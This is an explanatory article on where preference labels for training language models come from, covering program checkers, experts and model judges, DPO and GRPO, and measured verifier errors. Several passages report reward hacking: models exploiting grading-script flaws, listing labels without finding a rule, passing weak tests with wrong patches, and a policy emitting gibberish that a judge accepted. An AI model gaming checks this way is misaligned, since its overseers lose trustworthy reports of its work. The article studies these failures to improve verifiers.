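# Programs, experts and language models as sources of preference labels for training language models

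## What a preference label is and where it enters training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns grammar, facts and some capacity for reasoning, but it favours likely continuations over useful ones. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, calls the aim of predicting text "largely orthogonal" to helpfulness, honesty and safety. Developers therefore train the model further, and much of this later training uses judgements of the model's own answers.

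A preference label is a recorded judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another, or a score from which such an order follows. Labels come mainly from three sources. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects an answer by a fixed rule, for instance by comparing its last line with a reference answer, the stored solution to the problem. An expert is a person with professional or advanced academic knowledge of the task. A judge is a language model that compares or scores answers. Many of the best-known human labels came from hired contractors who were not experts in this sense. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups human annotators, trained scoring models, stronger language models and rules under the heading of feedback. This grouping makes sense because the training algorithm receives the label without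 any information about its origin.

### From a judgement to a change in the model

The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. The policy draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and training depends on that variety. The developers take a prompt $x$, sample several answers $y$ from the policy and pass them to a label source. An algorithm then changes $\theta$ so that the policy becomes more likely to write the answers with good labels and less likely to write the others. The developers repeat this process with the next batch of prompts.

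*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a single formula for the direction in which $\theta$ moves under most such methods:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} c\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The gradient on the right is the change that would make token $y_t$ more likely, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The label enters through the coefficient $c$, which sets the size and sign of that change. If the model is trained to imitate answers written by people, $c$ is 1 everywhere. If the developers keep only the correct samples, $c$ is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The methods below differ in how they turn labels into $c$. A label that covers a whole answer doesn't show which step was wrong, so a good label reinforces any mistaken steps along with the rest of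 the answer.

Some recipes collect answers and labels once, before training begins, while others sample new answers from the current policy during training. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments with a small model, the two approaches performed almost equally well at first. Fresh sampling did clearly better later, when the policy had moved away from the model that generated the stored answers.

### Pairs

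People find it hard to put a number on the quality of a text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in early experiments that labelers could not give consistent fine-grained scores, so they had them pick the best of four answers instead. People, and models too, can also often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on training after pretraining.

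A comparison gives an order but no distance. To get scores out of comparisons, most recipes use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

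If the two scores are equal, each response is equally likely to be preferred. If eight in ten raters prefer $y_1$, the score gap that fits is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons can therefore determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

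A reward model is a model that learns such scores from labels and then predicts them for new answers. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single number. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer of a pair, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$ the gap between their scores. Training minimises

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

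so the loss falls as the model scores the preferred answer further above the other. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which makes six from four answers and 36 from nine. Those pairs overlap heavily, since each answer turns up in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, and they cured this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

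The finished reward model can score any number of answers that no person has read. The policy then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. The usual algorithm for this step has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

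Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model can drop out altogether. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

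Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

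Each update in direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round get more weight, though all pairs have equal weight at the first step, when the policy and reference model are identical. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO with a reward model, and much simpler to run. However, as Liu and colleagues point out, DPO still reduces quality to one number and relies on the Bradley–Terry model to link that number to people's choices.

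### Scores within a group

A checker's verdict is already a score, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. What the algorithm still lacks is a standard of comparison, because a pass on a prompt that the policy always solves carries little information, while a pass on one that it nearly always fails carries a lot. PPO gets its standard from a value model, a second network of about the policy's size that predicts the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* did away with that network. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each answer the advantage

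$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Apart from a limit on the step size and a KL penalty, this advantage is the coefficient $c$ for every token of answer $i$. In *DeepSeekMath*, the rewards came from a reward model whose training data relied on rule-based verdicts about correctness. Later recipes such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) use a rule-based checker's verdict directly in the formula.

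With pass/fail rewards, if a share $p$ of the group passes, each passing answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failing answer gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. In a group of that size, the advantages are +1 and −1 if half the answers pass. If only one passes, it gets +7.9 and each of the others gets −0.13. A wrong verdict on a rare success therefore shifts the policy much more than a wrong verdict on a common one.

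If all the answers pass, or all fail, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage in such a group zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups. The treatment of this denominator also matters more widely. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) presents GRPO and two well-known variants as different operations on the group's standard deviation.

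### How the sources came into use

Human comparisons were the first source of labels. Ziegler and colleagues used them in 2019 to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles, and InstructGPT extended the approach in 2022 to the broad range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. Judges began to take over part of the labelling the same year, starting with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model applies a list of written principles. Training on a judge's labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Training on a checker's verdicts got its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in *Tülu 3* (2024). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, on about 30,000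 prompts of school mathematics, competition mathematics and checkable instructions. They acknowledge that others had already trained models on matching answers and on the results of running code. *Tülu 3* used PPO, and the pairing of checkers with GRPO spread after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of 2025. In October 2026, plain GRPO on final answers was still the baseline that *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) aimed to improve on.

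### One prompt, four answers

In an invented example, the prompt is "Write 16/64 in lowest terms and show valid working", and the reference answer is 1/4. The policy writes four answers. A checker compares each final result with the reference, the expert, a mathematics teacher, reads the working, and a judge gives marks between 0 and 1. The table shows each score with its advantage within the group in brackets.

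| Answer | Working | Result | Checker | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides both numbers by 16 | 1/4 | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.51) |
| B | Divides both by 8, but takes 64 ÷ 8 to be 7 | 2/7 | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.90) |
| C | Strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.5 (+0.30) |
| D | Subtracts 16 from both numbers | 0 | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.90) |

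The checker, the expert and the judge disagree only about C. It strikes out digits, which is not a valid way to simplify a fraction (it turns 16/61 into 1), but gives the right result here. With the checker's labels, GRPO strengthens C as much as A. With the expert's labels, it weakens C along with the plain failures. The judge gives C half a mark, which is above the group's mean of 0.375, so the update still makes C more likely.

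Pass/fail scores can be turned into pairs by ranking every accepted answer above every rejected one. The checker's two passes and two fails make four pairs: A over B, A over D, C over B and C over D. The expert's single pass makes three: A over B, A over C and A over D. The judge's marks produce all five distinct pairs from these two lists. The checker doesn't reverse any of the expert's pairs. Its mistake adds two pairs that the expert would not have made, C over B and C over D, and omits A over C, the only pair that compares sound working with unsound working that has the same result.

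Converting these pairs back to scores is harder. In the Bradley–Terry example above, raters split eight to two, and a definite gap between the scores fitted that split. With a checker, an accepted answer beats a rejected one every time, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, and no finite pair of scores fits best. The reward model's final scores then depend on when training stops and on what the model has learned from other prompts.

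Developers build preference pairs this way. Lambert gives two examples. In mathematics, they prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. For instructions that code can check, they sample one answer to a prompt that demands all lowercase letters and another to the same prompt without that demand, then confirm with code that the first answer obeys and label it as preferred.

### How labels go wrong

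Whether the checker was wrong about C depends on what the designers wanted. If they had cared only about the result, the checker would have been right. But they asked for valid working, which C lacks, so the checker was wrong. The training reward, which is the score the label source gives, can therefore differ from the true quality, which is what the designers want.

A label source's false positive rate is the share of bad answers it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of good answers it rejects. Of the four answers above, the checker accepted one of the three bad ones and the only good one, so its false positive rate is one in three and its false negative rate is zero. The checker was also 75% accurate, but that figure doesn't show which kind of error it made.

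Some errors are random, meaning they are unrelated to any feature of the answer that the policy could learn to produce. For example, a tired labeler may click the wrong button. Liu and colleagues describe models that capture part of this by multiplying the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability factor for each rater. A rater with a factor of zero chooses at random, and a rater with a high factor nearly always picks the better answer. Under such a model, random errors are most common when two answers are close in quality, and collecting more labels averages them out.

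An exploitable error is a false positive that depends on a feature the policy can learn to produce, and more labels of the same kind do not remove it. The checker's mistake over C is a mild case. The policy can strike out digits in any fraction, but the trick gives the right result for only a handful, and the checker would penalise the rest. The errors to worry about are those that earn reward on many prompts. Ziegler and colleagues may have encountered one in their work on summaries. Their models, trained on 60,000 human samples, mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labelers preferred these summaries even to human-written reference summaries, though not to a copy of the source's first three sentences. Some labelers apparently looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, which the policy could pass without summarising anything. The evidence is only suggestive, since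 the instructions had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying.

The true quality of an answer is seldom on record, so researchers often report agreement between raters instead. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices between two answers. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on the best of four answers about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but they agreed with their hired labelers on only 38% of the sentiment tasks and 46% of one set of summaries. Low agreement can mean carelessness, a real difference of taste, or two answers of about equal merit. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate, because labelers who all treat copied sentences as a sign of accuracy will agree while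 making the same mistakes. Even careful annotation can produce wrong labels. *DeepSeekMath* says that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of judgements by trained annotators on single steps of mathematical solutions, though its only support for the figure is a comment on the dataset's code page.

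## Checking answers with programs

A checker can label an answer only if someone has first put the requirement into a form that a computer can test. This is usually a stored final answer for a competition problem, a set of tests for a programming task, and a statement in a formal language for a theorem. Labeling then takes little work, since nobody has to read the answers.

Most requests to a language model, such as those for a letter of condolence or advice on a contract, have no single correct reply that a program could check against. Developers also leave out many problems that do have definite answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that training sets often exclude mathematics problems whose answers contain words or complicated notation, because rule-based checkers handle them badly. The choice of checker therefore affects which problems the policy is trained on, as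 well as which answers earn a reward.

### Format and countable instructions

The simplest checkers don't need a reference answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a product description of at most 50 words, all in lowercase, with the word "waterproof" exactly twice. A program can split the text at the spaces and count the pieces, compare the text with a lowercase copy of itself, and count the matches for "waterproof". If the prompt asks for a data format such as JSON, the program can try to parse the answer and reject it if parsing fails. The checkable instructions in *Tülu 3*'s training data were of this general kind.

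Even when a program only counts words, the programmer has to make decisions that the instruction doesn't specify. A program that splits text at spaces counts "well-known" as one word, but a reader might count two, so the program can reject an answer that the reader would consider the right length.

These checks do not test an answer's content, so fifty lowercase words of nonsense would pass if two of them were "waterproof". The same problem occurs in harder tasks whenever the program tests only for something that accompanies a good answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes a logic benchmark in which the model should work out a general rule from examples. The checker tests only whether the model assigns the right label to each example. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one without finding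 any rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Matching a final answer

Answer matching begins with a format check too. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a marked place, usually inside `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The checker extracts this answer and normalises it by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, dollar signs and variant commands for the same fraction. It then compares the result with the reference answer.

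The comparison can be strict or lenient. One of the checkers examined in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) works in stages. It first compares the two strings character by character. If they differ, it reads both as numbers and accepts a small relative difference. If that fails, it passes both to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which tries to show that the expressions are equal.

The fraction problem from the previous section has the reference answer 1/4. If a response ends in `\boxed{ 0.25 }`, normalisation removes the spaces, and the answer then fails the string comparison but passes the numerical one. A response that ends "so the answer is one quarter" has no box, so a strict checker rejects it before comparing anything. A checker accepts `\boxed{25\%}` only if the programmer wrote it to handle percentages.

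A matching answer doesn't show that the working is correct, which is how answer C in that example got full marks for striking out digits. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures this gap using decisions under written rules that exist as code, where, unusually, a program can check the reasons for a decision as well as the decision. In choices between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation, a reward based only on the outcome picked the unfaithful one 50.4% of the time. This is expected, because such a reward doesn't depend on the explanation, but it shows that a correct result can be little evidence that the reasoning given for it is sound.

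### Good answers that matching rejects

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each final answer agreed with the reference answer. Two people made the same judgments on 1,000 examples, some from a science dataset, and agreed with GPT-4o almost completely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

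They report precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are good, and recall is the share of good answers that the checker accepts, so the false negative rate is one minus the recall. On answers from a strong reasoning model, three popular checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics. Their recall was lower:

| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mean in mathematics | General science |
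|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two interpret LaTeX. In mathematics, the three rejected between 7% and 14% of good answers on average. In general science, where answers contain more words and units, they rejected between 42% and 65%. One rejected answer was 45° where the reference was π/4, in a problem that asked for an angle. Another was $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ where the reference was $\binom{n}{4}$, the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from $n$.

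Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower for stronger models. They attribute this to stronger models solving problems with complicated answers, which have more correct forms. If so, a checker that works well at the start of training may get worse as the policy improves.

GPT-4o was told that it didn't need to solve the problem, only to decide whether the answer matched the reference. A precision of 0.99 therefore means that accepted answers nearly always agree with the reference, not that they are necessarily correct.

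Xu and colleagues looked only at rejections. A reasoning model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected 226,000 answers that contained a boxed final answer. Two language models re-examined these, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it. About 87,000 (38.5%) passed, and a manual review of 200 of them found one mistake. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then differences of notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

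The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, while a false negative rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. The abstract of *TinyV* makes the two easy to confuse by saying that over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million, and 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers is about 87,000. If the other 774,000 answers all passed and were all correct, the false negative rate would be 87,000 out of 861,000, or roughly 10%. It would be higher if many of those 774,000 had no box or were wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar figure of 10.4% for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

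Some of these rejections have trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites has made an error, so no human or model needs to judge the verdict. Other rewrites were deliberately wrong, to test whether checkers would accept them. In total, the 43 kinds of rewriting produced 307,420 verdicts.

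The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewritings. Two of them used the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, with different extraction settings. They accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, and disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Earlier work had attributed failures to the interpretation of difficult formulas, which is much harder to fix.

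The staged checker that ends in SymPy accepted 87.3% of the equivalent rewritings and rejected none. It returned no verdict on the other 12.7%, usually because the parser crashed. A training pipeline that scores a crash as zero would still penalize the policy for those answers.

The configurations probably differ less in practice than these figures suggest. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages aren't based on exactly the same inputs. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin made up to cover rare notation, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%. Models also add full stops and line breaks less often than the audit did. The figures show which forms a checker rejects, but not how many answers it would reject during training.

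The audit also found one systematic false positive. The staged checker accepts numbers that differ from the reference by at most one part in 10,000. It rejects 1,001 when the reference is 1,000, but it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. The other three configurations rejected every such answer. This tolerance is reasonable for measured quantities but not for counts. A policy would have trouble exploiting the error, though, because it would first have to nearly solve the problem.

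### Running code against tests

For code, the checker extracts the program from the response, runs it on stored inputs in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can't damage anything), and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The answer usually fails if any output is wrong, or if the program crashes or takes too long.

Larger tasks work similarly. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, each task comes from the history of a public Python project. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model gets the project's code and a description of a reported problem, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The checker runs two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group already passes and should keep passing, which guards against patches that break something else.

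The sandbox also has to keep the model away from the solution. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how it runs the benchmark. Its precautions include cutting off network access and deleting all project history after the date of the report, because the later history contains the human fix. Such precautions matter for any task in which the model can run commands. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks that found they exploited flaws in the grading scripts in up to 22.3% of cases. Tightening the environments cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks.

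Even an isolated sandbox can only test a program on the inputs that someone stored. Suppose the task is to return the largest of three numbers, and the tests use (1, 2, 3), (10, 20, 30) and (5, 5, 5). A program that always returns the third number passes all three tests, but it would fail a fourth test with (3, 2, 1).

Test suites have often been too small to catch many mistakes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, by having a language model propose new inputs and then mutating them automatically. With about 80 times as many tests, pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, fell by up to 19.3–28.9% depending on $k$. Most of the new tests were redundant. A version with 47 times fewer tests was about as effective, so a suite's effectiveness depends on whether any of its tests exposes the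 mistake.

MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, while its extended version, MBPP+, has roughly a hundred. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests rejected. But on inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, and the extended tests had apparently rejected acceptable code in the other cases.

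*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the source of the MBPP comparison, emphasizes that these false positives are systematic, since the same wrong program passes the same weak tests each time the policy writes it. But a program that happens to pass three tests on one task seldom helps on another, which limits what the policy can learn from the mistake.

Tests for whole projects are no safer. In work that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of SWE-bench, on the first attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. A deliberate search finds more loopholes than ordinary attempts at the tasks would, but reinforcement learning also searches for whatever passes the tests.

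### Correct code that tests reject

SWE-bench Verified also has the opposite problem. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task, and keeping 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138.

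In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws class diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before the tests check its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original developers fixed in the same change.

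These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and flawed tests can cause such failures. The 59.4% corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks in the same way.

A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on such a task would reward recall of one project's history over skill at repairing software.

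OpenAI recommended that others switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 public tasks, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which software agents and human engineers then examined separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). One individual's audit of the full set, included in the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This estimate is lower partly because the audit counted only tasks that a correct solution can't pass. OpenAI's totals also include tasks with misleading descriptions and tasks with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in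 9.4% of the benchmark.

Both benchmarks took their tests from real software projects, where developers write tests to confirm a change they have just made. The developers don't need to allow for other solutions, and they can rely on context that the task description lacks. Their tests can therefore reject correct solutions, an exception to the usual rule that matching rejects too much and testing accepts too much. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who wrote it than on its type.

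### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. Lean is the best-known such language in work on language models. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, and the policy then writes a proof. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The surrounding software also has to reject proofs that contain `sorry`, a placeholder that lets a proof compile with only a warning.

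A proof assistant's kernel accepts a formal proof only if its reasoning is valid, so the policy can't get credit for a correct result with a mistaken derivation, as it can when only the final answer is matched. The kernel also accepts valid proofs no matter how unusual they are. But it can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

It is easy to get this wrong. Consider the statement

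```lean
theorem t (x : ℝ) (h1 : x > 2) (h2 : x < 1) : x = 17
```

which asks for a proof that a real number above 2 and below 1 equals 17. No such number exists, so the assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean will accept a short proof, although it establishes nothing of interest. The opposite mistake makes a true theorem unprovable. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If someone states the rule $a - b + b = a$ for natural numbers, the formal version is false, because 3 − 5 + 5 comes out as 5.

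Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that listed 4,833 possible defects, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. The defects included empty statements, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which lower them. The risk of such defects is higher when a model does the translation. In another study in the review, a system automatically translated answers to ordinary mathematics problems into formal statements and then tried to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Most of these errors probably came from the translation, since the kernel is unlikely to have caused them.

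### When the reference answer is wrong

If the reference answer is wrong, a checker rejects the correct answer and accepts only the mistaken one, even if its extraction and comparison are perfect. When answers are numbers, the policy will seldom produce the same wrong number, so usually every answer in the group fails and the prompt gives GRPO no training signal. The damage is greater when the policy tends to make the same error as whoever wrote the reference, because training then rewards that error.

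Estimates of how often this happens vary with the dataset. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval's tasks, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They also describe an experiment in which researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately false references. However, 16.4% of these answers were correct, because the original references were incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

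The surest remedy is to check the references again, which was the only remedy that worked in that experiment. A correction to the training algorithm failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

Adding tests has a similar limitation. Developers can generate thousands of new inputs automatically, but if they get the expected outputs by running the reference solution, they copy its bugs into the tests. Tests that a language model writes may be worse. In the study of deliberately wrong patches, 61.9% of the model's repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch, which replaced false positives with false negatives. A more careful procedure that ran each new test in a container before keeping it repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

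Developers can also concentrate on repairing the worst test suites. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an audit before training, in which the model writes sample solutions and the researchers look for those that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16 samples per task were enough to predict where the weak tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the problem.

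### A second opinion on rejected answers

Since answer matching rarely accepts a bad answer and often rejects a good one, an obvious repair is to reconsider only the rejections. A judge with the reference answer in front of it looks at each answer that the checker has turned down and can overrule it. Let $a$ and $b$ be the checker's false positive and false negative rates. Among the answers that the checker rejects, let the judge accept a share $u$ of the bad ones and miss a share $v$ of the good ones. The combined rates are then

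$$\text{false positives} = a + (1-a)\,u, \qquad \text{false negatives} = b\,v$$

The false negative rate can only fall and the false positive rate can only rise. If the checker starts with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.10$, a judge with $u = 0.05$ and $v = 0.4$ cuts the false negative rate from 10% to 4% but raises the false positive rate from 0% to 5%.

Xu and colleagues built such a judge, TinyV, from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 159,000 answers, half of them correct, to reply only "True" or "False". They argue that it is needed partly because false negatives limit what a policy learns from GRPO. Early in training on hard problems, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong in 50% of the groups, while the larger models that served as annotators did so in 35%. The policy had therefore solved about 15% of the prompts at least once but learned nothing from them.

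When TinyV reviewed rejected answers, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one 7-billion-parameter policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Training took about 6% longer. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, which the researchers assembled from problems whose answers are hard to match. On the other three benchmarks, the first policy averaged 49.7% with TinyV and 49.5% without it, and the second averaged 56.9% with TinyV and 55.3% without it. Prime Verifier graded those three, so it may have missed some improvement. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported TinyV's false positive rate.

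Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement with several judges and found that it can fail badly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had no previous instruction training, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. Each answer went first to Hugging Face's checker, and a judge reviewed those it rejected. To detect false rewards, they had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and compared its scores with the training reward.

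Their first judge was a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with no special training for the job. Using it raised the policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer. To improve this judge, they had it repeatedly assess answers to about 1,000 problems, kept the assessments that agreed with GPT-4o, and trained it further on those. The new judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, had higher precision and recall, but the policy trained with it did worse. The table also includes general-verifier, a judge of the same size from another group. The precision and recall figures are for the answers that the checker had rejected.

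| Judge reviewing the rejections | Precision / recall | Mathematics, trained on DeepScaleR | Mathematics, trained on Skywork-OR1 | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 0.68 / 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The figures for R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B come from the best checkpoint of each run, before or during the collapse. On DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's scores fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as `{`, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted as equivalent to the reference answer. On the science questions, the policy ended slightly below the 36.4 it had scored before any training.

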